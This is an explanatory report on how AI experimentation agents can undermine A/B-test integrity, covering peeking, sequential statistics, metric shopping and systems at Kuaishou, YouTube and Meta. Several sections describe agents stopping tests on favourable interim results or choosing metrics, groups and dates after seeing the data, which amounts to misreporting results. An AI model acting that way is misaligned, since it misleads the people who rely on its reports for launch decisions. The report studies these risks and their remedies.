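# Integrity risks when AI agents design, run and interpret their own controlled experiments

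## Online controlled experiments and the work agents now do in them

Companies run A/B tests, formally called online controlled experiments, on the users of their own websites or apps. Software randomly assigns each user to the current version (the control, or A) or a changed version (the treatment, or B), and the company compares how the two groups behave. Online shops, search engines and video platforms use these tests to decide whether to keep a new checkout page or a different ranking formula.

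People used to supply the ideas and judgement for these tests, while software tallied the results. An experimentation agent is an AI system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out one or more steps of an experiment by calling tools. It may propose a change, write the code, start the test, read the results or recommend a launch. In 2026, teams at Kuaishou, Google and Meta published accounts of using such agents on products with very large numbers of users.

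### From hypothesis to launch decision

Suppose an online shoe shop makes visitors open an account before they can pay, and 5% of visitors buy something. A designer suspects the account page drives buyers away. The designer's hypothesis is that letting people pay as guests will raise the conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy).

If the shop randomly assigns customers to the current checkout or to guest checkout, the two groups shop during the same weeks and are alike on average in haste, income and everything else, whether or not the shop can measure it. If their conversion rates then differ by more than chance would produce, the checkout page is the cause. Without random assignment, the shop could switch everyone to guest checkout and compare this month with last month, but a holiday or a sale might explain the difference. It could also offer both options and compare the people who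 chose each, but those groups may differ in other ways, such as how much of a hurry they are in. For this reason, *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) recommends observational studies and other less trustworthy methods only where a controlled experiment is impossible.

Before the test starts, the shop has to decide what to measure and how many visitors it needs. The measure that determines the test's result is its primary metric, here the conversion rate. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of the 2020 textbook by Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, uses the term "overall evaluation criterion" for a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective, such as active days per user.

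The number of visitors depends on the smallest improvement worth finding. Say guest checkout is worth building if it lifts conversion from 5.0% to 5.5%. By convention the shop wants a power of 80%, which is the probability of detecting a lift of that size if it is real. It also accepts a 5% risk of a false positive, a test that declares an effect where there is none. The standard formula then gives the size of each group:

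n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.050 × 0.950 + 0.055 × 0.945] ÷ 0.005² ≈ 31,200

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The term in square brackets is the natural variation in whether people buy. The divisor is the square of the hoped-for lift, so a lift half as large needs about four times as many visitors, roughly 122,000 per group. For the original lift, the shop rounds up to 32,000 per group, which takes two weeks at 4,600 visitors a day.

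At the end, 1,600 visitors in the control group (5.00%) and 1,728 in the treatment group (5.40%) have bought something, a difference of 0.40 percentage points. At this sample size, two groups seeing the same page would typically differ by about 0.18 points by chance (the standard error), so the observed difference is 2.28 standard errors from zero. The p-value is 0.023, which means that if guest checkout had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about 23 of every 1,000 tests.

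The shop can also compute a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.06 to 0.74 points. Effects inside that range fit the data reasonably well, and effects outside it fit poorly. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the 95% is how often such intervals contain the true effect, on average, over many uses of the method, provided that every use is valid.

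The p-value is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the shop can declare a statistically significant improvement, but it still has to decide whether to launch. The interval includes effects close to zero, and even the best estimate is smaller than the half-point improvement that the designer thought would justify the work. Guest checkout may also bring more fraud or fewer returning customers. In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued six principles on p-values, listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), including that business decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

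People easily misread p-values. The calculation assumes that guest checkout has no effect, so a p-value of 0.023 does not mean there is a 2.3% chance that it has none. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, teachers, students and professionals interpret such results. Misunderstandings of this kind were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A company that lets an agent summarise its tests therefore cannot count on readers to notice a misinterpreted p-value.

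### Integrity and imprecision

The integrity of an experiment is the match between what someone claims a result shows and the procedure that produced it. Integrity differs from precision. If the shop had tested only 3,200 visitors per group and seen the same two conversion rates, the confidence interval would have run from −0.69 to +1.49 points. That result would be imprecise, but the interval would not mislead readers, and more visitors would narrow it.

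Suppose the full test gave the same rates and the same p-value of 0.023, but the analyst had first looked at two other metrics, found nothing, and reported conversion because it came out well. Or suppose the analyst had dropped a bad weekend. The summary would look the same, but it would no longer be true that a useless change would produce such a result in only 23 tests out of 1,000. Collecting more visitors would not fix this, because the analyst could make the same choices again with the larger sample.

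Greenland and colleagues treat a p-value as a test of every assumption behind its calculation. The usual textbook definition treats it as a test of one hypothesis, with all the other assumptions taken as true. One of those assumptions is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A small p-value can therefore mean that the change works, that someone broke the protocol, or that someone selected the result because its p-value was small, and readers cannot tell which from the p-value alone. The American Statistical Association's demand for "full reporting and transparency" follows from the same point.

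An experiment can lose integrity without anyone acting in bad faith. A fault in the software that assigns users can break the match as thoroughly as an analyst who wants a bonus. An experiment with integrity can still give the wrong answer, since a properly run test at the 5% level declares an effect in one out of twenty cases where there is none. But a company knows that error rate in advance and can plan around it. When an agent chooses and carries out several steps, anyone checking the match needs to know what it did at each of them.

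### Proposing and building the change

Agents can now generate the hypotheses that experiments test. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes ExperiGen, in which one agent generates hypotheses and another examines them against data. The system started with the idea that forms in a web page's footer convert poorly and arrived at the more specific claim that centred forms with a soft shadow have conversion rates 3.8 times as high. A regression that controlled for the form's position and the type of page supported this claim, but the evidence was observational, and pages with attractive forms may differ in other ways too. A Fortune 500 consumer brand then split its page traffic evenly between its usual design and the new one. The paper reports a statistically significant effect from this randomised test, which supports the design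 change but does not by itself confirm the figure of 3.8.

The most complete agent systems are built for recommendation, the software that chooses which videos or products each user sees. *AgentX* (2026), by the AgentX Team at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a system released in June that covers nearly every step from idea to verdict. A Brainstorm Agent proposes ideas using records of earlier launches, documentation of the company's software, data queries and research papers. It scores each idea on fit with the goal, supporting evidence, feasibility and risk. Ideas that need more data wait in a separate list. Those that are ready and pass automatic checks go to a human reviewer, who can approve, revise, defer or reject them.

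A Developing Agent then writes the production code. The main danger is code that reads well but does the wrong thing. Before the engineers added checking tools, the agent could invent a plausible name for a data field that did not exist, and the code looked reasonable. At other times it wrote a correct scoring formula but failed to connect it to the live system, so the change did nothing. An A/B test of such a change would compare the control with itself, and the company could wrongly conclude that the idea had failed. AgentX now has to look up every field before using it, and each change stays behind a switch that is off by default.

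Kuaishou's A/B Agent has the narrower task of tuning recommendation strategies for online shopping over successive tests (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, *A/B Agent*, 2026). The system breaks the records of past experiments into separate strategies, each with its settings, outcome and risks, and files them in a tree by business area, stage and goal. Given a new request, it retrieves the closest precedents and drafts a strategy. Five other agents grade the draft, and the feasible candidate with the best overall score goes to a live test.

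*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that splits the work between a fast offline loop and a slow loop that uses live traffic. The fast loop runs every five minutes. Its agent, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes changes to the recommendation model's structure, training or reward definition. The agent then trains the altered models and scores them on stored data. It drifted towards trivial variations, such as a learning rate of 0.1 followed by one of 0.11, until the engineers told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation.

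### Running the test and choosing the next one

The slow loop at YouTube runs once a day and has five phases. Its agent ranks the candidates and picks the most promising few, trains them, assigns them live traffic, collects the results, and shuts down experiments that have fallen out of the ranking. Both loops read and write a shared journal of every configuration tried and how it performed. The offline scores take little time and compute but are only a proxy for long-term user satisfaction, which is the company's goal. The live metrics are a closer measure of it but take days or weeks to arrive.

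In AgentX, an Evaluation Agent assigns users to groups, releases the change to a small share of traffic first, and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. To be kept, a change must improve its primary metric by at least a minimum amount, and the improvement must be statistically significant. The change must also do no unacceptable damage to guardrail metrics, which it is not meant to improve. The system stores the reason for each failure so that the Brainstorm Agent can avoid repeating it.

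*AgentX* describes a case in which the result of one test shaped the next. To raise watch time in Kuaishou's main feed, the Brainstorm Agent chose from five ideas the one that favoured videos people share, save or replay. In the first test, user watch time rose by 0.021%, too little to be statistically reliable, and the number of active devices fell by 0.023%. The Evaluation Agent's explanation was that low-quality bait also attracts shares and replays. The second version counted the signal only above a threshold and varied its weight with how active each user was. In a new test, watch time rose by 0.071%. The agent's explanation is plausible, but the second version also changed the base score to which the signal was attached, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

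A/B Agent repeats this cycle until the gains level off, the experiment budget runs out or guardrail metrics rule out further changes. It compares each version with its predecessor and with alternatives tried alongside it, then either adjusts the settings or looks for another strategy. Five rounds took eight days.

### What the systems achieved

The AgentX Team reports a three-week deployment in which three copies of the system, working in parallel, produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for release to all users. The review mainly removed ideas that could not run, leaving the live tests to find those that did not work. In 64.7% of rejections, another experiment or a holdout already occupied the setting that the agent wanted to change. Weak hypotheses and expected null or harmful results together accounted for 1.2% of rejections.

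The ten changes brought a cumulative gain of 0.561% in the time users spend in the app and more than 100 million renminbi a year in revenue. Each copy of AgentX ran about 12 experiments at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer working by hand, and produced 3.7 times as much gain in app time per week. However, 5.1% of the engineers' ideas reached release, compared with 2.7% of AgentX's, and the engineers' released changes had larger effects. The 0.561% came from eight changes to the main feed, or about 0.07% each, while engineers gained about 0.2% per released change, judging by their published weekly averages. AgentX's advantage therefore comes from running many tests and accumulating small effects, which need the largest samples to distinguish from noise.

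In a separate study of new recommendation models, better offline scores often did not lead to better live results. AgentX completed 180 experiments on public datasets, and 104 of them beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model. The team sent 22 to live tests. Five had positive results, and two qualified for release.

Jiang and colleagues compare A/B Agent's five rounds with the result of expert tuning. Each round used 10% of live traffic, with a control group of the same size. The main metric was gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold.

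| Strategy | Tuning time | Change in merchandise value | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, final version | 14 days | +2.679% | −0.22 to 5.58 |
| Agent, round 1 | 1 day | +1.123% | −3.38 to 5.62 |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 day | +2.566% | 0.20 to 4.93 |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 days | +2.902% | 0.38 to 5.43 |
| Agent, round 4 | 2 days | +3.253% | 1.41 to 5.10 |
| Agent, round 5 | 2 days | +4.829% | 2.38 to 7.27 |

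The agent finished sooner, and its last strategy beat the control, but it is less clear whether that strategy beat the experts'. The two estimates differ by 2.15 percentage points, but if both intervals are 95% intervals from independent tests, the interval for that difference runs from about −1.6 to +5.9. The data are therefore compatible with the experts' strategy being as good or slightly better. Jiang and colleagues also report positive gains across all guardrail metrics. All four estimates are above zero, but all four intervals include zero. A reader could take the sentence to mean that the strategy improved those metrics, which the test did not establish. This is a gap of integrity in the sense defined above, even though the same table contains every number needed to see it.

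Wang and colleagues list nine improvements across two parts of YouTube, also with intervals. Six of the nine produced statistically significant gains on the site-wide metric, between 0.03% and 0.08%. Two of the other three were meant to make training more efficient, and with them the system cut training time to an eighth. On average, the agent's improvements did better than 64% of the launches that engineers had produced by hand over six months on the site-wide metric, and better than 73% on the metric for the relevant part of the site. The system ran on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with between one and ten for the manual process, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. The nine improvements are successes selected from this much larger number of experiments. It is fair to compare them with the engineers' launches, which are also successes, but they don't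 show how often the agent's ideas succeed.

In Kuaishou's follow-up work, *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report that 560 of 636 completed offline experiments scored above the company's existing model. This could easily be misquoted as a success rate, but they note that it is not one, because many experiments started from a version that already scored above that model. In the setting with the longest record, they could compare 77 follow-up experiments with all of their predecessors, and 7 set a new best. They also report live gains from the five latest launch reviews, including 10–15% in customer acquisition efficiency and 0.3–0.8% in watch time. Those five had already passed selection, so they also do not show how many experiments failed.

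### What people still decide

All of these systems involve people, but in different roles. At Kuaishou, a reviewer approves AgentX's ideas before any code is written, staff look at alerts from guardrail metrics, and a launch review precedes full release. Yang and colleagues accordingly define autonomy as agents continuing their research without a new request for each experiment, but within goals that people set and behind deployment gates that people control. The experts who oversee A/B Agent have a smaller role: they intercept risks to the system as a whole, but do not modify the agent's strategies or intervene in judging the benefit of those strategies. At YouTube, engineers present the initial research idea and review the final metrics.

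That last review depends on figures the agent collected. An engineer who sees a gain of 0.06% with a narrow interval can judge whether the gain is worth having. But to judge whether the interval is valid, the engineer would also need to know how many candidates the agent tried, when it stopped each test and what it left out. A company can therefore have a person approve results while nobody inspects the procedure that produced them.

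Most use of agents in experiments may be far more modest than this. Optimizely, which sells testing software, lists ready-made agents in *Experiment and analyze* for single tasks such as planning an experiment, checking it for conflicts with others and prioritizing ideas. The best evidence on what people ask for comes from Meta, where a team built an assistant for employees who run A/B tests. The team had imagined automated decisions and even automated hypotheses, but *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, "simple result fetching remains the dominant use case". Results and their analysis made up 45% of requests, diagnostic and health checks 20%, questions about what a metric means 15%, data exports 8%, troubleshooting 7% and conceptual questions 5%.

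These shares come from one tool at one company, and they partly reflect what the tool is for. Meta's assistant retrieves, validates and diagnoses results but leaves the launch decision to the experimenter, so users had little reason to ask it for more. The figures also count requests rather than experiments, and a user can schedule a request to run unattended every morning. Still, Meta has the means to automate further and its own team expected demand for it, so the figures are a reason not to treat AgentX or the YouTube system as typical. Even plain retrieval raises the question of integrity, because the person asking still picks the metric, the group of users and the dates, and Daley and colleagues note that they can change any of these with another request in a few seconds.

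## Stopping a test when the result looks good (peeking)

The shoe shop in the earlier example chose its sample size in advance and calculated one p-value at the end of the two weeks. Statisticians call this a fixed-horizon test, and the 5% risk of a false positive holds only under those conditions. Peeking means checking such a test repeatedly while it runs, and stopping or extending it based on the results so far. Testing software makes this easy because its dashboards update the p-value as visitors arrive, and an agent can check them as often as its schedule allows.

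### How repeated looks add up

Suppose guest checkout has no effect. The shop looks at the data after one week and again after two, and declares an effect if either p-value is below 0.05. Of 1,000 such tests, about 50 reach significance at the first look, and the shop stops them. The other 950 continue, and about 33 of them reach significance at the second look. That makes about 83 false positives, or 8.3%.

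The second look adds 33 false positives rather than another 50 because the final data include the first week's visitors, so the two results tend to agree. If the shop had let all 1,000 tests run to the end, only about 17 of the 50 early results would still have been significant, because the rest were temporary fluctuations.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated such probabilities in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). McPherson condensed the main results into two simple tables for doctors in 1974 (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the probabilities for equally spaced looks and the stricter threshold that keeps the overall false-positive risk at 5%.

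| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive at p < 0.05 | Threshold that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

These figures include errors in both directions. Half of the errors favour the new version, so with 20 looks about 12% of useless changes would pass as improvements, compared with 2.5% after a single look.

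The risk of a false positive grows more slowly with each look, because each one adds a smaller share of new data. It reaches 37% at 100 looks and 53% at 1,000. It never stops growing, because whenever the sample doubles, half of the data are new and the result has another real chance of reaching significance. With unlimited looks, a change with no effect is certain to reach significance eventually.

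### Winners, near misses and losers

The arithmetic above describes a shop that stops as soon as it sees a winner. Extending a test that narrowly missed significance also raises the false-positive rate, although *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard this as a legitimate way to gain power. If the shop doubles the sample after every non-significant result and tests once more, it has taken two looks, and its false-positive risk is 8.3%. If it does so only when the p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.10, the risk is about 5.8%. Extending a near miss once therefore adds little risk, but repeatedly extending tests until they reach significance adds a lot. The extra data also make real effects easier to detect, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out.

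Stopping a test early because the new version is losing does not raise the rate of false improvements. The shop drops the change without declaring an improvement, and the tests that continue still get a single analysis at the planned size. But stopping early reduces power, the chance of detecting a real improvement. If guest checkout really raised conversion by half a percentage point, it would still be behind after the first day in about 22% of tests and after the first week in about 2%, so a shop that drops whatever trails on day one will discard many good ideas. The shop also cannot present a stopped loser as proof of harm, because stopping when the result looks bad raises the rate of false findings of harm.

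### What people do when they can peek

Evidence conflicts on how often human experimenters stop a test because it has reached significance. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) studied 2,101 experiments that companies began on the Optimizely platform in April 2014. The dashboard labelled a version a winner once its "chance to beat the baseline" reached 95%, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.10. Users could stop a test at any time.

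The data recorded each experiment's daily results and whether it ended that day, so Berman and colleagues could compare experiments just below the threshold with those just above it. These should be nearly identical, so a jump in the stopping rate at the threshold is evidence that people were reacting to it. They estimate that 57% of the experimenters whose tests came close to the threshold stopped because of it. Among those tests, the practice raised the share of declared effects that were false from 33% to 42%. Another version of the study, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, estimates that 73% of these experimenters stopped because of the threshold and that the share of false effects rose from 33% to 40%. The direction is the same in both, but the gap between 57% and 73% suggests that the estimate depends on how the analysis is done.

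By contrast, Miller and Hosanagar's *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* found little or no sign of p-hacking in 2,482 experiments by 245 firms between 2014 and 2017. The firms used a platform that moved a metric to an "actionable" part of the dashboard when its p-value dropped below 0.05. The paper looked for a cluster of final p-values just under 0.05, which should appear if firms stopped tests at that moment. Simulations indicated that this method would have detected even a modest amount of p-hacking. The published version, *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, reaches the same result with 2,270 experiments by 242 firms. It suggests that firms may have learned to avoid the practice, or may have economic reasons to, since they bear the cost of a false result.

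Both findings could be right, because the platforms, customers and thresholds differed. The methods also differed. Berman and colleagues observed each day whether experimenters stopped, whereas Miller and Hosanagar had to infer the decision from the final p-value. A firm that checks once a week may see the p-value fall from 0.20 to 0.01 between checks and stop, which leaves no cluster of p-values just under 0.05. However, Berman and colleagues measured every experiment by clicks anywhere on the page, the platform's default goal, and acknowledge that some experimenters may have been pursuing a different goal.

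Neither study settles what agents will do. Many of the people in them evidently ignored the green label. An agent told to keep whatever is significant will act every time it sees a result cross the significance threshold, so the classical figures may describe agents better than they describe people. This consistency also makes the problem easier to analyse, provided the company publishes or records the agent's stopping rule.

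### What the agents' stopping rules allow

YouTube's live agent ends experiments based on a daily ranking, which mostly stops losers. The main harm is therefore lost statistical power, especially as Wang and colleagues mention no minimum running time. False positives become a concern when an engineer reviews a surviving candidate for launch. That review would be peeking if a good result prompted it, but not if it were a single look on a date fixed in advance. The paper specifies neither a review date nor a sample size, and it reports no sequential correction for repeated looks.

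This could matter for one of its results. The agent tuned four settings of the reward definition using live metrics alone, and found a good combination in two weeks. The gain on the relevant part of the site was 0.21%, about five standard errors from zero, which repeated looks would hardly ever produce by chance. The site-wide gain was 0.05%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.08%. Those rounded figures imply a p-value between 0.005 and 0.03, while Pocock's threshold for 15 looks is 0.0086. The site-wide gain may therefore miss the threshold if the interval comes from a test that the agent checked daily for two weeks, but it passes the usual threshold of 0.05 if the interval comes from a fresh test that engineers read once.

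*AgentX* comes closer to the classical problem, because its verdict of keep, extend or discard makes it possible to stop early on a winner or extend a near miss. Its monitoring agent may not judge significance from real-time figures, must exclude the current day's data, and compares the days elapsed with a minimum and a maximum duration. These rules prevent hasty verdicts on a few hours of data, but they don't correct for repeated looks. With a minimum of 7 days and a maximum of 14, for example, two looks alone would bring the risk of a false positive to 8%, and daily looks would raise it further. The description of the evaluation stage includes methods for reducing noise but no sequential correction.

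The possible error is large. In Kuaishou's three-week deployment, 10 of 100 live tests qualified for release. If all 100 changes had been useless, looking at each test once would have produced two or three significant improvements, and looking 20 times without correction would have produced about 12. These figures don't estimate how many of the ten were false, because nothing indicates that AgentX took 20 looks, and a change also had to reach a minimum effect and pass its guardrails. But a reader cannot interpret the ten without knowing the stopping rule. The testing platforms at Google and Kuaishou may also correct for repeated looks automatically, with the papers leaving this out.

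### Planning the looks in advance

The oldest remedy is a group-sequential test, which sets the number of looks in advance and uses a threshold stricter than 0.05 at each one, as in the last column of the table. Pocock applies it to a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses. At the last analysis, the p-value was below 0.05 but above the required 0.0158, so he calls the superiority of one drug combination "interesting but inconclusive".

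The threshold can differ between looks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule for five looks starts at 0.000005 and rises to 0.0417, so an early result must be overwhelming to stop the test, while the last analysis uses a threshold close to the usual 0.05. Another method, alpha spending, distributes the 5% false-positive rate over time, so the number of looks doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

These tests require surprisingly little extra data. In an example from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a trial that needs 168 patients with one analysis needs at most 220 with ten, and it often stops sooner. With three looks and a real effect of the expected size, Pocock's rule uses on average 72% of the sample that a single-analysis trial needs, and O'Brien–Fleming uses 80%. If there is no effect, the averages are 114% for Pocock and 101% for O'Brien–Fleming.

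Corrected thresholds do not remove the bias in the estimated effect, however, because a test tends to stop early when chance has exaggerated the difference. In a simulation with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, the trials that reached significance showed an average effect of 0.53. An agent that adds up the gains from tests it stopped early will overstate the total, even if every change works.

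### Tests that remain valid at any time

An anytime-valid test allows unlimited looks at the data without a preset schedule. It is often based on an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the change has no effect. A large e-value is evidence of an effect.

A bet shows how this works. Assume the shop knows that 5% of visitors buy with the current checkout, and it bets that guest checkout converts 5.5%. It starts with a stake of 1. For each guest-checkout visitor who buys, it multiplies the stake by 0.055 ÷ 0.050 = 1.10. For each one who leaves, it multiplies the stake by 0.945 ÷ 0.950, or about 0.995. If guest checkout has no effect, the expected multiplier is

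0.050 × (0.055 ÷ 0.050) + 0.950 × (0.945 ÷ 0.950) = 0.055 + 0.945 = 1

so the bet is fair. A gambler cannot raise the expected winnings from a fair game by choosing when to leave. Now suppose a useless change had more than a 5% chance of ever bringing the stake to 20. The shop could then leave at 20 and have an expected stake above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The shop can therefore check after every visitor and declare an effect when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of error. For any other risk α, the limit is 1/α.

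In practice the shop does not know which lift to bet on. The mixture sequential test of Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, spreads the stake over many possible effects θ, with weights given by a distribution H:

Λₙ = ∫ [f_θ(data) ÷ f₀(data)] dH(θ)

Here f_θ(data) is the probability of the data if the effect is θ, and f₀(data) is their probability if there is none. An average of fair bets is still fair, so the same limit of 1/α applies. If H is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the formula becomes

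Λₙ = √[V ÷ (V + τ²)] × exp[d²τ² ÷ (2V(V + τ²))]

where d is the observed difference between the groups and V is its variance (the square of the standard error). The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the largest Λ so far, or 1 if that is smaller. In an A/B test the shop has to estimate the baseline conversion rate, so Johari and colleagues use a normal approximation that is accurate only with large samples.

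After two weeks, the shop's result was a difference of 0.40 points with a standard error of 0.18. With τ set to 0.5 points, Λ is 3.3 and the always-valid p-value based on that look is 0.30, compared with 0.023 for the fixed-horizon test. To be significant at this sample size, the difference would have to be about 0.34 points with one planned look, 0.46 with 15 planned looks under Pocock's rule, and 0.54 with the mixture test. If conversion stayed at 5.0% and 5.4%, the shop would need about 58,000 visitors per group with the mixture test, instead of 32,000. But if guest checkout had brought conversion to 6.0%, the shop could have stopped at about 10,500 per group.

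Johari and colleagues found a similar trade-off in more than 40,000 past experiments. Compared with a fixed-horizon test designed for exactly the observed effect, their sequential test sometimes finished sooner but could need two to three times the sample. When they assumed that the designer had misjudged the effect by 30% or 50%, which they consider quite likely in practice, the sequential test was typically much shorter. Johari advised Optimizely, which introduced the method in January 2015, and his two co-authors worked there. Despite these ties, assuming a misjudged effect is reasonable, because designers run experiments to measure effects they don't yet know.

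### Whether agents need a formal guarantee

Michael Scott Lindon of Netflix argued in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2026 that agents need anytime-valid methods. His main example is the canary test, in which a company gives new software to a small random group of devices and watches for faults. The company must stop a bad release quickly, so it has to check the data continuously. Agents can now read the changed code, guess which change caused a fault, edit the code and run another canary test. Lindon argues that such an agent will check accumulating data and follow up borderline results without intending to deceive, because it is optimizing for finding an answer. He concludes that "formal statistical guarantees are the only protection available".

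Some statisticians would dispute that peeking invalidates a result. Gelman (2018) explains in *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* why running an experiment until it is significant and then stopping is not cheating from a Bayesian standpoint. Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior judgement of how likely different effects are, and the answer does not depend on why data collection ended. Georgiev (2024) objects in *The frequentist vs Bayesian split in online experimentation* that the core problem with peeking is the loss of error guarantees, and that several software companies responded by adopting measures that offer none. Gelman's argument concerns what to believe after one experiment, given a sound prior. A company whose agent runs 100 experiments a week also wants to know how often useless changes will pass, which does depend on the stopping rule.

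Even so, Lindon's conclusion is too strong. The testing software could withhold the estimated effect until the planned end, an option that Evan Miller raised in *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (2010). Pocock likewise advised some secrecy about interim results in cancer trials, because those results influence the doctors taking part. An agent cannot stop on a p-value it has no access to, so this protection, like a mathematical one, does not rely on the agent's restraint. A company can also repeat each winning test on new visitors and analyse the repeat only once. After 20 looks, 12% of useless changes pass as improvements. Only 2.5% of those would pass again, or about 3 in 1,000 of all useless changes.

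Lindon could reply that a duration fixed in advance and a fresh test are also formal guarantees. That would justify the word "only", but his argument would no longer favour anytime-valid tests over simpler ones. His case is strongest for canary tests, where hiding the data would be too risky. For a product test that runs two weeks anyway, a company could use an anytime-valid alarm for harm and hide the estimated benefit until the end.

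An anytime-valid test also corrects only for the choice of when to stop. If an agent follows three metrics, each with its own valid test, and reports whichever reaches the threshold of 20 first, the risk of a false positive can be nearly 15%. Lindon therefore wants to combine these tests with corrections for many metrics and for long series of experiments.

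## Choosing metrics, groups and dates after seeing the results

Metric shopping means choosing the metric, user group, dates or exclusions to report after seeing which give a favourable result. It can happen without any peeking. The shoe shop could run guest checkout for exactly the planned two weeks, analyse the complete data, find no change in conversion, and then notice that tablet users spent more per order in the second week. The p-value for that comparison may be calculated correctly, but if the shop reports the comparison as the outcome of the test, it leaves out all the others it would have reported had they been favourable.

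Peeking at results as data arrive gives a useless change more chances to look successful, and so does metric shopping, which means trying many metrics on the same data. Johari and colleagues treat both as p-hacking, because in both someone searches for a significant result without adjusting the calculation for the search. The two overlap when an analyst chooses a test's end date after seeing the results.

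*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used this kind of freedom to get a statistically significant result for an impossible effect from real data. It reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). The first version of the write-up described 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for father's age. The full version reported 34 students, a third song, ten further measures and a check for significance after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

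### How the chances add up

Suppose guest checkout has no effect on anything, and the shop compares 20 independent metrics. Each has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Counting only false improvements, the chance is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%.

| What the analyst can choose from | Chance of at least one false positive |
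|---|---|
| One planned comparison | 5% |
| Four separate weeks | 19% |
| Every seven-day window in 28 days | close to 40% |
| 20 metrics, each pair with a correlation of 0.5 | about 42% |
| 20 independent metrics | 64% |
| 100 independent metrics | 99% |

A 28-day test contains four separate weeks but 22 seven-day windows, because a window can start on any of the first 22 days. Neighbouring windows share six days of data and tend to give similar results, so the risk of a false positive is lower than the 68% for 22 independent comparisons, but still about twice the risk for four separate weeks.

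Real metrics are rarely independent either. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) notes that the metrics in an A/B test depend on each other in complex ways because they come from the same users. The 64% is therefore an upper estimate for 20 typical metrics.

An agent that can choose among five metrics, six user groups and 22 time windows has 660 possible analyses. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher with much less freedom. Choosing among two correlated measures and their average produced a false positive in 9.5% of samples. When the researcher could also add participants once, adjust for gender and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate rose to 60.7%.

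If the shop always removed just the one day least favourable to the new version from a 14-day test, the share of useless changes that pass as improvements would rise from 2.5% to about 6%.

### Exploration and confirmation

It is fine to look at many metrics. A drop in tablet orders may reveal a broken button, and an unexpected gain may suggest a better product. Exploratory analysis searches the data for ideas like these, while confirmatory analysis tests an idea chosen before seeing the data. The shop makes a mistake if it finds an idea through exploration and then presents the same data as confirmation.

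Daley and colleagues at Meta think experimenters may look anywhere in the data when debugging, but should base a launch decision on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed beforehand. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers either to label exploratory findings as exploratory or to repeat the design and analysis exactly with new data. The shop could therefore run a second test with tablet users' spending as its primary metric.

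A significant result can disappear when the experiment is repeated on new data. In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), Gelman and Loken describe three psychologists who found a large, significant link between political extremism and seeing shades of grey as black or white. If the first estimate was right, a repeat had a 99% chance of reaching significance. The psychologists set the protocol, then collected a large new sample and got a p-value of 0.59.

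### When dropping a day is right

Suppose that in another run of the test, 5.0% of control visitors and 5.3% of treatment visitors buy something. With 32,000 visitors per group, the p-value is 0.086. The engineers then discover that on day nine the software stopped recording guest purchases for several hours. It logged 80 purchases in the treatment group that day, instead of the usual 120 or so. Without day nine, the treatment rate is 5.4% and the p-value is 0.017.

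The shop should drop the day, even though this makes the result significant. The fault removed purchases from one group only, so keeping the day would bias the comparison against guest checkout. Slow sales on a public holiday would not justify dropping that day, because both groups shopped on it.

To defend the exclusion, the shop needs evidence of the fault that does not depend on the result, such as the server's error log. It should also be able to show that it would have dropped the day even if doing so had raised the p-value. The simplest way to show this is to have someone who has not seen the results make the decision. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents by barring those that rebuild and review the data from estimating the treatment's effect on any outcome. Simmons and colleagues add that anyone who removes observations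 should also report the result with them included, so readers can see how much depends on the exclusion.

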